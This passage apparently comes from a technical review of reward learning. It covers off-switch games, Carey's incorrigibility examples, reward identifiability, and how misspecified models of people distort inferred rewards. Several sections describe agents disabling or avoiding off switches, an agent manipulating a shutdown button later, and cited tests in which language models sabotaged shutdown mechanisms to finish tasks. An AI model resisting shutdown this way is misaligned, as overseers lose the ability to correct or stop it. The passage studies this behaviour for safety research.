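Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their model assumes the off switch is the robot's only source of information about the reward, and that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn, and then decide. In the three-state example, an agent that could learn θ by watching the person would receive an average reward of 10.1. If leaving the switch on meant a 5 per cent chance of a mistaken shutdown while it learned, that average would fall by about 0.5, so the agent would disable the switch if doing so reduced its reward by less.

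One reply is that an agent that has learned the person's true preferences no longer needs correction. In its essay, MIRI accepts this but doubts that anyone knows how to write a prior that would lead to the right preferences. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour but isn't sure which colour that is. The AI would welcome corrections about the colour, but if its prior ruled out a world without paperclips, no correction could persuade it to stop making them.

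Trying to keep the agent permanently uncertain by giving it questions that no observation can answer would not give it a lasting reason to leave decisions to people. If human behaviour reveals nothing about the answers, the agent has no reason to think that people would choose better than it would. It would then average over the remaining uncertainty and act as if it had a fixed reward function, in line with the mean-reward theorem. If human behaviour does reveal the answers, the agent can learn them by watching people, so its uncertainty need not last.

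A more promising reply is that the robot will keep meeting new situations. A robot that has learned everything about grass and dirt is uncertain again when it first sees lava, so it has a new reason to ask. This reply still relies on reward uncertainty, and it works only if the robot's hypotheses allow that lava could be bad.

### When the reward function contains a mistake

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructs cases where the true reward function is not among the robot's hypotheses. In one, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. There is a 10 per cent chance that the programmers have made a sign error, which would make the robot believe the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ.

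The faulty robot is uncertain about θ and updates on what the person tells it. But it expects the risky action to be worth either 2 or 54, so it takes that action whatever it concludes about θ. In 5 per cent of cases, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, and the person loses 50 points. This lowers the average by 2.5 points, more than the 2 points the person can gain at best.

Carey then adds an off switch and tries several ways of making the robot comply with it. The last column shows whether the person can still expect a net benefit.

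| Design | What the faulty robot does | Best average for the person |
|---|---|---|
| The robot decides whether to obey the switch | Ignores it | Negative |
| Built-in rule to obey the switch | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| Same rule, but the robot can avoid the switch | Avoids it | Negative |
| Large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, but so does a working robot | 0 |
| Compensation for the reward lost by shutting down, when avoiding the switch costs a little | Shuts down | 0.9 |
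| Same compensation, when avoiding the switch pays a little | Avoids it | Negative |

With the built-in rule, the person tells the robot to take the safe action, then to shut down if it doesn't. A working robot earns 1, and a faulty one earns 0. This design needs only one small part of the robot to work correctly, whereas an uncertain robot defers reliably only if its whole prior and reward function are right.

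The off-switch theorems don't apply to these cases because they assume that the robot has the correct posterior. Carey argues that this assumption fails in exactly the situations an off switch is for. People want to be able to shut a system down when everything else has gone wrong, including its model of what they want. The example shows that uncertainty about θ gives no protection against an error that every value of θ shares. It is deliberately extreme, since a single sign error turns a loss of 50 into a gain of 54, and it doesn't show how often real errors would be this harmful.

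### Other reasons to defer

Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, argue that reward uncertainty is necessary for safe deference but not sufficient. They prove a version of the off-switch result for a robot that learns a person's utility from comparisons. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy comparisons each, a robot that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while robots that kept a posterior sometimes did. The result is stronger if answering the robot takes any effort, because a robot that is certain of the person's utility then never defers, even to someone who makes no mistakes.

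They then drop the assumption that people can rank every pair of options. Suppose option x is 4 points better than y on one of a person's values and 3 points worse on another. If forced to choose, the person gives the two values roughly equal weight, but the exact weight varies between occasions, with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average x is 0.5 points ahead, but its lead has a standard deviation of 0.7, so the person picks y about 24 per cent of the time. If x were 0.5 points better on both values, they would pick it every time.

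A robot that expects a single, consistent ranking will treat these reversals as mistakes. It will then underestimate the person's reliability and have less reason to defer. Benavoli and colleagues propose letting people say that neither option is better. The robot learns a separate utility for each value and ranks one option above another only when the first does better on every value. Under this rule, deferring to someone who makes no mistakes is never worse than acting alone, even if the robot has no uncertainty.

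Deferring is permissible for a robot that knows the person's values exactly, but the robot gains nothing by it. If the person does make mistakes, such a robot still does better by acting alone. Allowing for incomplete preferences therefore corrects an error in how the robot judges the person, but the robot's positive reason to defer still comes from uncertainty.

They make a different argument about shutdown, based on a theorem by Elliott Thornley. The theorem shows that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer its shutdown button to be in one position and will try to keep it there. They also cite tests in which language models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

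A designer can't guarantee that the robot will obey an instruction to shut down or keep running by giving it a finite bonus for obeying. In the three-state example, rewards range from −10 to 12, so a bonus of more than 22 would outweigh anything at stake in one choice. But with two choices the stakes could reach 44, and with enough choices they would exceed any fixed bonus. An infinite bonus would make every obedient option infinitely good, so the robot couldn't choose between them.

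Benavoli and colleagues instead have the robot compare options first by whether they obey the instruction, and consider the task reward only to break ties. Such preferences are non-Archimedean, meaning that no amount of one good can make up for the loss of another. This argument doesn't depend on reward uncertainty. A robot that knew θ exactly would still shut down when told to, so fully updating its beliefs would not remove its reason to obey.

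The drawback is that the designer has to build this priority in. The researchers show that a robot could easily fail to learn it from examples. For example, if the data don't record what the person had asked for, the robot learns to prefer whichever is more common, shutting down or staying on. Absolute priorities are also hard to apply to vaguer rules. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that gave absolute priority to not killing might refuse to drive. An instruction to shut down is clearer, although someone still has to make sure that stopping is safe, as a pilot does when an aircraft's autopilot switches off.

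The proposal is close to Carey's built-in rule and may share its weakness. In the model, the robot can't influence whether the person gives an instruction. If it could, obeying an order to stop and never receiving one would be equally good by the top criterion, so the task reward would break the tie, often in favour of preventing the order. Benavoli and colleagues don't model how decisions unfold over time, and they note Thornley's observation that an agent may accept a loss now so that it can manipulate the shutdown button later.

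## Whether behaviour can determine the reward

Averaging, caution, further learning and deference all rely on the posterior, and choosing a target gets easier as the posterior narrows. But more evidence doesn't always narrow it, because different reward functions can predict exactly the same behaviour. A reward function is identifiable if unlimited evidence of a given kind would single it out. Suppose, as a best case, an agent can watch a person for as long as it likes and has a correct model of how that person acts.

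### Changes that leave behaviour the same

Adding the same constant to every reward doesn't change behaviour in a task of fixed length, as discussed under cautious rules. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that it can change behaviour when plans differ in length. Someone who loses 1 point per step will hurry to the exit. If we add 2 to every reward, the same person gains 1 point per step and does best by never leaving.

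Multiplying every reward by a positive number also preserves the ranking of plans. In the Boltzmann model, it has the same effect as multiplying β by that number, so an observer who doesn't know β can't tell the two apart.

The third change, potential shaping, is less obvious. Andrew Ng and colleagues described it in 1999. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, called its potential, and let the new reward for moving from s to s′ be

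R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Along a path that starts in s₀ and continues through s₁, s₂ and so on, the discounted extra reward is

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + … = −Φ(s₀)

because every term except the first cancels with its neighbour. All plans that start in s₀ therefore change by the same amount, and the person has no reason to act differently. In a task that never ends, adding a constant is the special case in which Φ is the same everywhere.

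### The most rewarding state can change

Suppose a visitor to a funfair can sit on a bench or join the queue for a ride. The queue always leads to the ride and the ride back to the bench, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The visitor dislikes queueing and loves the ride. Shaping with Φ = 10 for the ride and 0 elsewhere adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward for queueing and subtracts 10 from the reward for the ride. The long-run values in the table assume that the visitor acts optimally.

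| State | Original reward | Shaped reward | Original long-run value | Shaped long-run value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bench | 0 | 0 | 19.9 | 19.9 |
| Queue | −3 | 6 | 22.1 | 22.1 |
| Ride | 10 | 0 | 27.9 | 17.9 |

Queueing and then riding is worth −3 + 0.9 × 10 = 6 with the original rewards and 6 + 0.9 × 0 = 6 with the shaped ones, so the visitor joins the queue equally often. But shaping changes the most rewarding state from the ride to the queue. Ranking the states by long-run value instead doesn't avoid this change, because shaping moves the ride from first place to last.

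This ambiguity is harmless if the agent can only help the visitor make the same moves as before, since joining the queue is optimal under both reward functions. It matters if the agent can reach a target in a new way. Suppose a robot has a pass that takes the visitor straight from the bench to the ride. Under the original rewards, using the pass raises the value of the bench from 19.9 to 47.4, but a robot that maximises the shaped rewards ignores the pass and keeps the visitor queueing. A state may have a high inferred reward because the visitor values the state itself or because of what usually follows it.

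Ng and colleagues proved that shaping preserves the best policy in every environment, though the proof applies to this example only if the shaping formula also covers the new moves. Going from the bench straight to the ride would then earn an extra 9 points, and the robot would use the pass. But the visitor has never made that move, so the data provide no evidence that it should earn anything extra.

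### How many reward functions fit

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, work out exactly which reward functions fit a given policy. They assume a person who values some randomness in their own choices, with a weight λ that plays the role of 1/β. For such a person, the probability π(a | s) of an action satisfies λ log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the long-run value of the action and V is that of the state. Writing Q as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and rearranging, gives

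R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states. Behaviour determines only the first term. Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can choose any function V at all and the resulting reward will produce the observed policy.

Counting the unknowns leads to the same conclusion. With n states and k actions, the reward consists of nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state add up to one. This leaves one free number for each state, which is enough to rank the states by long-run value in any order. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result from finite sets of states and actions to much more general spaces.

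Setting V to zero everywhere gives R = λ log π, which means the person chooses each action only for its immediate reward. Cao and colleagues observe that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly treat the demonstrator as short-sighted in this way.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Some evidence reveals more about the reward than behaviour does. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what would remain unknown even with unlimited evidence of each of several kinds. In the table, a person who makes noisy choices follows the Boltzmann model with a known β.

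| Evidence | What it cannot settle |
|---|---|
| An optimal policy | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Shaping, and how an action's reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| The exact total reward of every full path | Shaping with Φ = 0 at the start, and rewards on moves nobody can reach |
| Noisy comparisons of full paths | Shaping with equal Φ at every starting state, and rewards on moves nobody can reach |
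| Choices between gambles over full paths | The same, and positive scaling |
| Noisy comparisons of any pieces of paths | Only rewards on impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons of any pieces of paths | Scaling, in some environments everything except order and sign, and rewards on impossible moves |

Noisy comparisons reveal more than error-free ones because the error rate depends on how far apart the options are in value. Someone who never makes a mistake reveals only which option is better, which isn't enough when outcomes depend on chance. For example, outcomes worth 0, 1 and 1.5 have the same order as outcomes worth 0, 1 and 10, but the middle outcome is better than a coin flip between the other two only in the first case. Skalse and colleagues warn that the advantage of noise depends heavily on people making exactly the assumed kind of mistake, and on observing each pair compared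 many times.

Comparing pieces of paths would resolve the ambiguity in the funfair example. The robot could ask the visitor to choose between a minute on the ride and a minute in the queue, a choice the visitor never makes in ordinary behaviour. This is a reason for the robot to ask questions as well as watch.

Whether an ambiguity matters depends on how the agent will use the reward. Skalse and colleagues call an ambiguity tolerable if every reward function that fits the evidence leads to the same result for that use. By this standard, all the evidence in the table except error-free comparisons is good enough for finding the best policy in the same environment. Shaping is also tolerable for an agent that averages over its posterior, because shaping one hypothesis changes the expected total of every plan from the same start by the same amount. But shaping can change what an agent chooses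 under a worst-case rule, because that rule depends on the baseline.

Uncertainty about the reward matters much more in a new environment. Suppose an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, and behaviour shows only that the two rewards average 5. They could be 5 and 5, or 1,005 and −995. If the probabilities change to 0.51 and 0.49, the action is worth 5 in the first case and 25 in the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that the inferred reward of an action can be any number if its transition probabilities differ from those in training. The proof requires rewards that depend on the next state and have no upper limit. A prior that bounds the rewards, like Ramachandran and Amir's, also bounds the error.

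### What narrows the set

If the reward depends only on the current state, shaping is usually ruled out, because it would make the reward depend on the next state too. Cao and colleagues give an exact condition for deterministic environments. Two states are linked if the person can reach either of them from the same state by choosing different actions. State-only rewards are identifiable up to a constant if and only if chains of these links connect all the states.

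The funfair example fails this test. The bench and the queue are linked because the visitor can choose either from the bench, but nobody chooses between the ride and another state. If visitors could leave the queue and return to the bench, all three states would be linked. The reward for having queued would be the same whether they stayed or left, so we could infer how much they value what comes next from how often they stayed.

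The condition is useful only if the reward depends on the state alone. If it doesn't, the policy may fit no state-only reward, which would show that the assumption is wrong, but it may also fit one by coincidence.

Another approach is to observe people who share a reward function but differ in patience. Under the original rewards with γ = 0.2, queueing and then riding is worth −3 + 0.2 × 10 = −1, so an impatient visitor would stay on the bench. Under the shaped rewards, queueing and then riding would still be worth 6. Cao and colleagues prove that two discount factors, or two sets of transition probabilities, are enough to identify the reward up to a constant if the effects of actions vary enough. The funfair has too few different moves for this, so two levels of patience would rule out the shaped rewards in the table but not every alternative.

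Deadlines also help an observer identify the reward. Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021) study people who have a fixed number of steps left in an environment without chance, in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Near closing time, a visitor may have time to reach the front of the queue but not the ride. A visitor with the original rewards then has little reason to join the queue, but one with the shaped rewards still does. Under Cao and colleagues' version of the theorem, an observer who knew what the final state was worth could identify every reward in the funfair up to a constant by watching the choices of a visitor with three steps left.

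Randomness can make it impossible to infer the reward from behaviour. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, the next state is completely random whatever the person does. One state could be worth 10 points more than the rest without affecting the person's behaviour, because no action changes the chance of reaching it.

An observer that can design the environments learns the reward fastest. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the observer may choose any transition probabilities, a logarithmic number of experiments recovers the reward as fully as is theoretically possible. Real observers rarely have that freedom. Cao and colleagues note that even with suitable environments, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward if the environments are too similar. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification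 in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that removing all the ambiguity is unrealistic, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

### The prior decides what is left

If two reward functions R₁ and R₂ give the evidence the same probability, Bayes' rule leaves their relative probabilities unchanged:

p(R₁ | D) / p(R₂ | D) = p(R₁) / p(R₂)

Suppose the robot at the funfair considers only the two reward functions in the table and gives the original one prior probability q. The mean reward is 10q for the ride and 6 − 9q for the queue, so the ride has the higher mean if q is above about 0.32. Watching more visits would not change q, so the robot's choice between these targets depends entirely on its prior.

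*Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows that even a prior that treats all rewards alike makes some behaviour more likely than other behaviour. If every reward between −1 and 1 is equally likely, some policies are optimal for a larger share of the reward functions than others. Suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to a hall with two rooms, and only the rooms carry rewards. If we ignore discounting, each of the three rooms is equally likely to be the best, so the prior probability that the hall is the better choice is two thirds.

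Lazzati and Metelli instead construct priors that treat all policies evenly, and plan with the average of the reward functions that fit the behaviour. This is a clear rule for an agent that knows nothing else, but it is still a choice, because expecting people to prefer the door with more options isn't obviously a mistake. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) favours reward functions with few non-zero entries or a simple matrix structure. These assumptions also select one reward function from the set that fits the behaviour.

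### Separating preferences from mistakes

So far, the observer has known how the person turns a reward function into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They call the rule that turns rewards into behaviour a planner, and it includes all of a person's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer must find a planner and a reward function that together produce the observed behaviour.

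Any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour if it is paired with a planner that ignores rewards and always produces that behaviour. Seeing the person in more environments doesn't rule out any reward function, because the planner can fit the behaviour there too. If every reward function remains possible, then whatever the agent does, its loss under at least one of them will be at least half the largest possible loss.

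The natural response is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. Running the planner on the reward function reproduces the behaviour, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. Several absurd pairs come close to this minimum:

- The person behaves as observed regardless of reward, and the reward is always zero.
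- The person always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else.
- The person always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever they do and 0 for anything else.

A preference for simplicity also can't distinguish the true pair from its exact opposite, in which every reward has the reverse sign and the planner reverses it back, because the two programs differ by only a couple of short instructions. In the earlier three-state example, someone with β = 0.5 behaves exactly like someone with β = −0.5 and the opposite rewards. An agent that gave these two explanations equal probability would calculate a mean reward of zero for every state and have no reason to prefer any target.

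Armstrong and Mindermann argue less rigorously that the true pair is more complex than the absurd ones, and they present this as a conjecture. A sensible account of a person has to record which actions are mistakes and how serious they are. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The absurd pairs don't have to include such details. A program's length also depends on the programming language, and some contrived languages would make the true pair the shortest. The argument therefore assumes a reasonable language, which nobody has fully defined.

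### How modest the assumptions can be

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that the task can be done. People judge one another's preferences all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that don't come from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few such assumptions about planners and rewards would make it possible to infer the rest from data.

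Within the Boltzmann model, assuming that people choose better options more often than worse ones (β > 0) rules out the opposite rewards. If we assume the complete model, with β known, the results of Cao and colleagues apply again, and the remaining ambiguity is shaping. Observed behaviour can also rule out planners that could not produce it under any reward function. But it can't distinguish between planners that could, so part of the assumption about the planner always remains untested.

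Modest assumptions are enough for some decisions but not for others. An agent can learn that a person would rather walk on grass than lava by assuming little more than that people usually avoid what they dislike. But in the three-state example, A's mean is only 0.6 points above B's, so a small error about the person's biases could reverse the choice. People's own judgements are of limited help at this level of detail. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that assessments of the same behaviour differ between cultures, and that the order of questions can change what people report about their own values.

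An observer could also look at how someone makes a decision. In Armstrong and Mindermann's example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing. She wants to win if she calls because she thinks her cards are probably better, and to lose if she calls because his confidence suggests that he has the better hand. The action is the same in both cases, but inspecting her reasoning would distinguish them. The observer would still have to know which part of her reasoning stands for "I will probably win", and the parts of a human brain aren't labelled.

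### Rewards that nobody can observe

An agent can know exactly what each state is worth and still be unable to find out which state it is in. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, describes an agent that starts in a state worth 0.5 and has two actions. One always leads to a state worth 1 and the other to a state worth 0, but the agent doesn't know which is which, and its observations are the same whichever it takes. With γ = 0.9, an agent that thinks both possibilities equally likely expects a total of 5 whatever it does, while one that knew the answer would get 9.5. No experiment can provide the information needed to gain the extra 4.5 points.

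The agent can replace the hidden reward with its expected value and still choose the same plans, in line with the mean-reward theorem. Kosoy points out that this replacement hides the loss from not knowing the reward. Under the expected reward, even an informed agent earns only 5, so the uninformed agent appears to have no regret.

Kosoy's solution defines rewards by observable consequences instead of by labels in the agent's model. Someone who donates to prevent malaria may never see the result, but a person's survival makes a difference that somebody could measure. Kosoy proves that for every reward of this kind, some experiment gives an estimate that is correct on average. The experiment may be expensive or destructive. In one example, a machine shapes metal inside a closed box, and opening the shutter to check the result ruins it.

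This makes learning possible by restricting what the agent can care about. It excludes any value that makes no observable difference. Kosoy notes that it also doesn't seem to support an agent that should sacrifice itself for a good result, since the agent would make no observations afterwards.

### Whether people have a reward function

All of these results assume that a true reward function exists. In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) objects that uncertainty about which utility function a person has is different from uncertainty about whether they have one. A posterior over utility functions can express only the first kind, because the possibility that none of them is right has a prior probability of zero, which no evidence can raise.

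Spizzirri takes this possibility seriously because of the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If he was right, some conflicts between them have no correct resolution, whereas a utility function always ranks one outcome above another or gives them exactly equal value. More data can make this mismatch harder to notice. In Benavoli and colleagues' example, a person torn between two values picks x over y about 76 per cent of the time. After thousands of such choices, inference with a Boltzmann model would put almost all the probability on β times the difference in value being about 1.15, as if x were better and the person sometimes chose y by mistake.

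Benavoli and colleagues propose using separate utilities for separate values, which allows the agent to conclude that neither option is better. Spizzirri replies that this only postpones the problem, because the agent must still do something, and any choice implies some weighting of the values. But choosing an option doesn't commit the agent to the claim that it is better. The agent can leave the choice to the person, although Spizzirri doubts that people could make every such decision themselves.

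The objection is strongest when values conflict. If one target is better than another on every value, any positive weighting ranks them the same way, whether or not a single true utility function exists. If each target is better on a different value, the posterior mean still selects one, but that choice may reflect only the weights the model assumed or averaged.

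## What happens when the model of the person is wrong

Even with a correct model of how a person acts, an agent may be unable to tell several reward functions apart. With an incorrect model, it can rule out the true reward function and become certain of a false one. A model is misspecified if none of its hypotheses gives the evidence its actual probabilities. In practice, every model of human behaviour is misspecified, because people get distracted, misjudge their chances and follow habits that no simple formula captures.

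### Becoming certain of a false reward

Suppose someone turns left or right at the same junction every day. The agent's model predicts that they will go left 70 per cent of the time if the true reward parameter is θ and 40 per cent of the time if it is θ′. The true parameter is θ, but a habit that the model leaves out means they go left only 50 per cent of the time.

Each left turn multiplies the odds in favour of θ by 0.7/0.4 = 1.75, and each right turn multiplies them by 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. The average change in the natural logarithm of the odds is

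0.5 log 1.75 + 0.5 log 0.5 = 0.280 − 0.347 = −0.067

per turn. If the agent starts with even odds, then after 100 turns they are typically about 800 to 1 against the truth. Chance would still leave θ ahead in about 14 per cent of such runs, but after 1,000 turns it would do so in fewer than 1 in 2,000.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence determines which hypothesis wins. If the person takes action a with actual probability q(a), the divergence of a hypothesis from the person's behaviour is

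Σ q(a) log( q(a) / p(a | θ) )

where the sum runs over the actions. Here the divergence is 0.087 for θ and 0.020 for θ′, and the difference is the 0.067 by which the log-odds fall. Jewson (2026), in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification*, reviews proofs that, under fairly general conditions, the posterior gathers around the parameter with the smallest divergence, whether or not the model is correct.

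Some errors only slow the agent down. If the habit lowered the share of left turns to 60 per cent, the agent would still settle on θ, but at about a third of the normal speed. It would stop settling on θ if the share fell below about 55 per cent. *Bayesian Decision Making around Experts* (2025) describes a similar case, in which an agent trusts an imperfect expert too much and still learns the truth, but more slowly.

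More data usually corrects a wrong prior. *Learning from a Bandit Learner* (2026) simulated an observer with the wrong prior for one of four options. The observer's errors were largest early on and generally shrank over 2,000 rounds. But Jewson points out that more data generally can't correct a wrong likelihood. At the junction, more data only makes the agent more certain of θ′.

### How much error is too much

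Nobody will ever have a perfect model of a person, so reward inference is useful only if a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first show that this can fail. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose true reward is far from the inferred one. They give this person narrow spikes of probability at every action in the data, which together contain too little probability to change the person's overall behaviour much.

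Real people are unlikely to behave like this, and Hong and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that as a reward parameter rises, an action that has become less popular never becomes more popular again. The expected squared error in the inferred parameters is then at most

(2/c) × (divergence between the person's behaviour and the model)

where c measures how strongly the log-probabilities curve, and the divergence is an average over the states the person visits. Halving the divergence therefore halves the limit on the error.

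This limit can be too loose to be useful. Suppose a person has a discount factor of 0.90, the observer assumes 0.91, there are five actions, and no reward is larger than 1. The formula in the paper then guarantees only that the divergence is below about 11. A model that used no information about the person and gave all five actions equal probability would have a divergence of at most 1.6.

The experiments were more encouraging. In grid worlds and a moon-landing game, the simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping, cared too much about the near future, misjudged the engine's power or were still learning to play. Small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. Ten real people also played the landing game and tended to crash because they misjudged gravity. As Hong and colleagues mixed more of this behaviour into the model, the observer's estimate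 of the intended landing site improved steadily. But each experiment had only one unknown number, and the theory assumes that the data are enough to identify the reward.

*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) studies which errors in the model are harmless. A wrong β is harmless if the observer knows the person's whole policy, because it only rescales the rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how harmful other errors can be. It compares reward functions by how they rank policies, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders.

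They prove that any error in the discount factor, however small, can lead to a reward function almost unrelated to the true one. Potential shaping explains why. Suppose the person's γ is 0.90, the observer assumes 0.91, and the true reward includes a shaping term with a potential of 1,000 for one state. This term has no effect on the person's behaviour. But to the observer it looks like harmless shaping plus a penalty of 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 points for each arrival in that state. To explain why the person doesn't avoid the state, the observer can add a 10-point bonus that isn't part of the true reward. Errors in the transition probabilities can have similar effects.

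Small errors in the observed policy can also be serious. If a person chooses left 50.1 per cent of the time and the observer estimates 49.9 per cent, the observer infers the opposite preference. Skalse and Abate's measure treats this as a complete error because it ignores the strength of preferences, although acting on the mistaken inference in the same environment would do little harm because the preference is so weak.

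These theorems show that inference has no general guarantee, but they don't show that typical errors are large. The discounting example needs a potential a hundred times larger than the resulting mistake, so a prior that limits the size of rewards also limits the size of the mistake. Skalse and Abate accept that restricting the possible rewards might help, as long as the true one remains among them. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a newer positive result of this kind. If a reward function close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour in every environment, the learned reward does about as well as the expert in new environments, apart from the usual error from limited data.

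Larger biases do more harm to the inference. In *Human irrationality* (2021), treating a biased person as Boltzmann-rational damaged the inference far more than the bias itself did. For example, a simulated person who could see only four steps ahead walked to a nearby reward and never noticed a better one further away. Inference under the Boltzmann-rational model wrongly implied that the distant reward could not be much better.

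### Options the person never considered

A model of the person also includes a list of the options they had. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging keeps them from noticing a cheaper, larger packet. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

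The researchers tested such mistakes in grid worlds with lava. A simulated person chose the best demonstration from one list, and the robot interpreted it as if it had been chosen from a different list. Regret is how much less reward the robot earned than it would have with the correct list, so negative regret means the mistake helped.

| Robot's list compared with the person's | Was the best option on the person's list? | Mean regret |
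|---|---|---|
| Too short | Yes | 0.04 |
| Too long | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some options missing, others added | Yes | −0.001 |
| Too long | No | 0.23 |
| Some options missing, others added | No | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes made no difference to what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few very high regrets, the largest 24.7. In one example, the person had only two routes, both bad, and chose the one with slightly less lava. The robot assumed that the person could also have taken several better routes, so it concluded that the person preferred long routes through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest that assuming too many options is safer than assuming too few.

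These experiments used randomly generated lists. More recent work models the causes of such oversights. For example, *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) includes the person's attention in its model of how they plan.

### Teaching or just acting

The same action can mean different things depending on why the person does it. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) compares people who simply carry out a task with people who are showing someone else how to do it.

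An observer who assumes that the person is just acting applies Bayes' rule as usual to a path j and gets p(R | j). A teacher anticipates this and chooses a path with probability

p(j | R, teaching) ∝ p(R | j)^α

where a larger α means a greater effort to be clear. Suppose two equally long paths lead to a goal, one over white tiles and one over an orange tile. White tiles are safe. The orange tile is equally likely to be safe or to subtract 2 points. With β = 1 and α = 5, the observer should draw the following conclusions.

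| Path taken | Probability that orange is safe if the person is just acting | Probability that orange is safe if the person is teaching |
|---|---|---|
| White | 36% | 2% |
| Orange | 81% | 99.7% |

When people are just acting, half of those who know that orange is safe still take the white path for no particular reason, whereas a teacher who knew this would almost certainly have walked on orange. A robot that sees someone take the white path and mistakes this ordinary behaviour for teaching would therefore be 98 per cent sure that orange was dangerous. Mistaking teaching for ordinary behaviour leaves the robot less certain than it could be, which is usually easier to correct.

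The human participants behaved differently when teaching. In a task with coloured tiles, people who were showing which tiles were safe revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 times for those who were only collecting points. A standard IRL algorithm also learned the rewards more accurately from the teachers, even though it assumed that they were only collecting points. But Ho and colleagues had prevented the algorithm from giving any coloured tile a positive reward. Without this restriction, it might have inferred that safe tiles had a positive reward when someone repeatedly walked over them.

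### Learning the biases from data

Researchers could try to learn how people plan instead of assuming it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to imitate simulated people on 7,000 grids with known rewards. They then used the network to find the rewards that best explained behaviour on another 1,000 grids. The table shows how much of the maximum reward an agent earned by planning with the inferred rewards.

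| Simulated person | Network assumes optimal planning | Network assumes Boltzmann model | Network learns the person's planning | Exact planner assumes optimal planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% | 98.1% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% | 8.7% |
| Boltzmann-rational and easily tempted | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% | 47.7% |
| Average of all 12 types | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% | 71.9% |

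Learning the person's biases worked best on average. But when the person was optimal, replacing the exact planner with a neural network lost about 11 percentage points, more than most biases did.

Shah and colleagues also tried learning the planning and the rewards together, with no known rewards. This earned 86.4 per cent when the network started out as an optimal planner. Without that start it earned only 2.6 per cent, as one might expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) continues the work that uses known rewards.

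A compromise is to list plausible kinds of mistakes and infer how common each one is. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for language models playing a repeated game. It infers each model's preferences, along with how precisely the model chooses, how far ahead it plans, how often it lapses and how strongly it tends to repeat itself.

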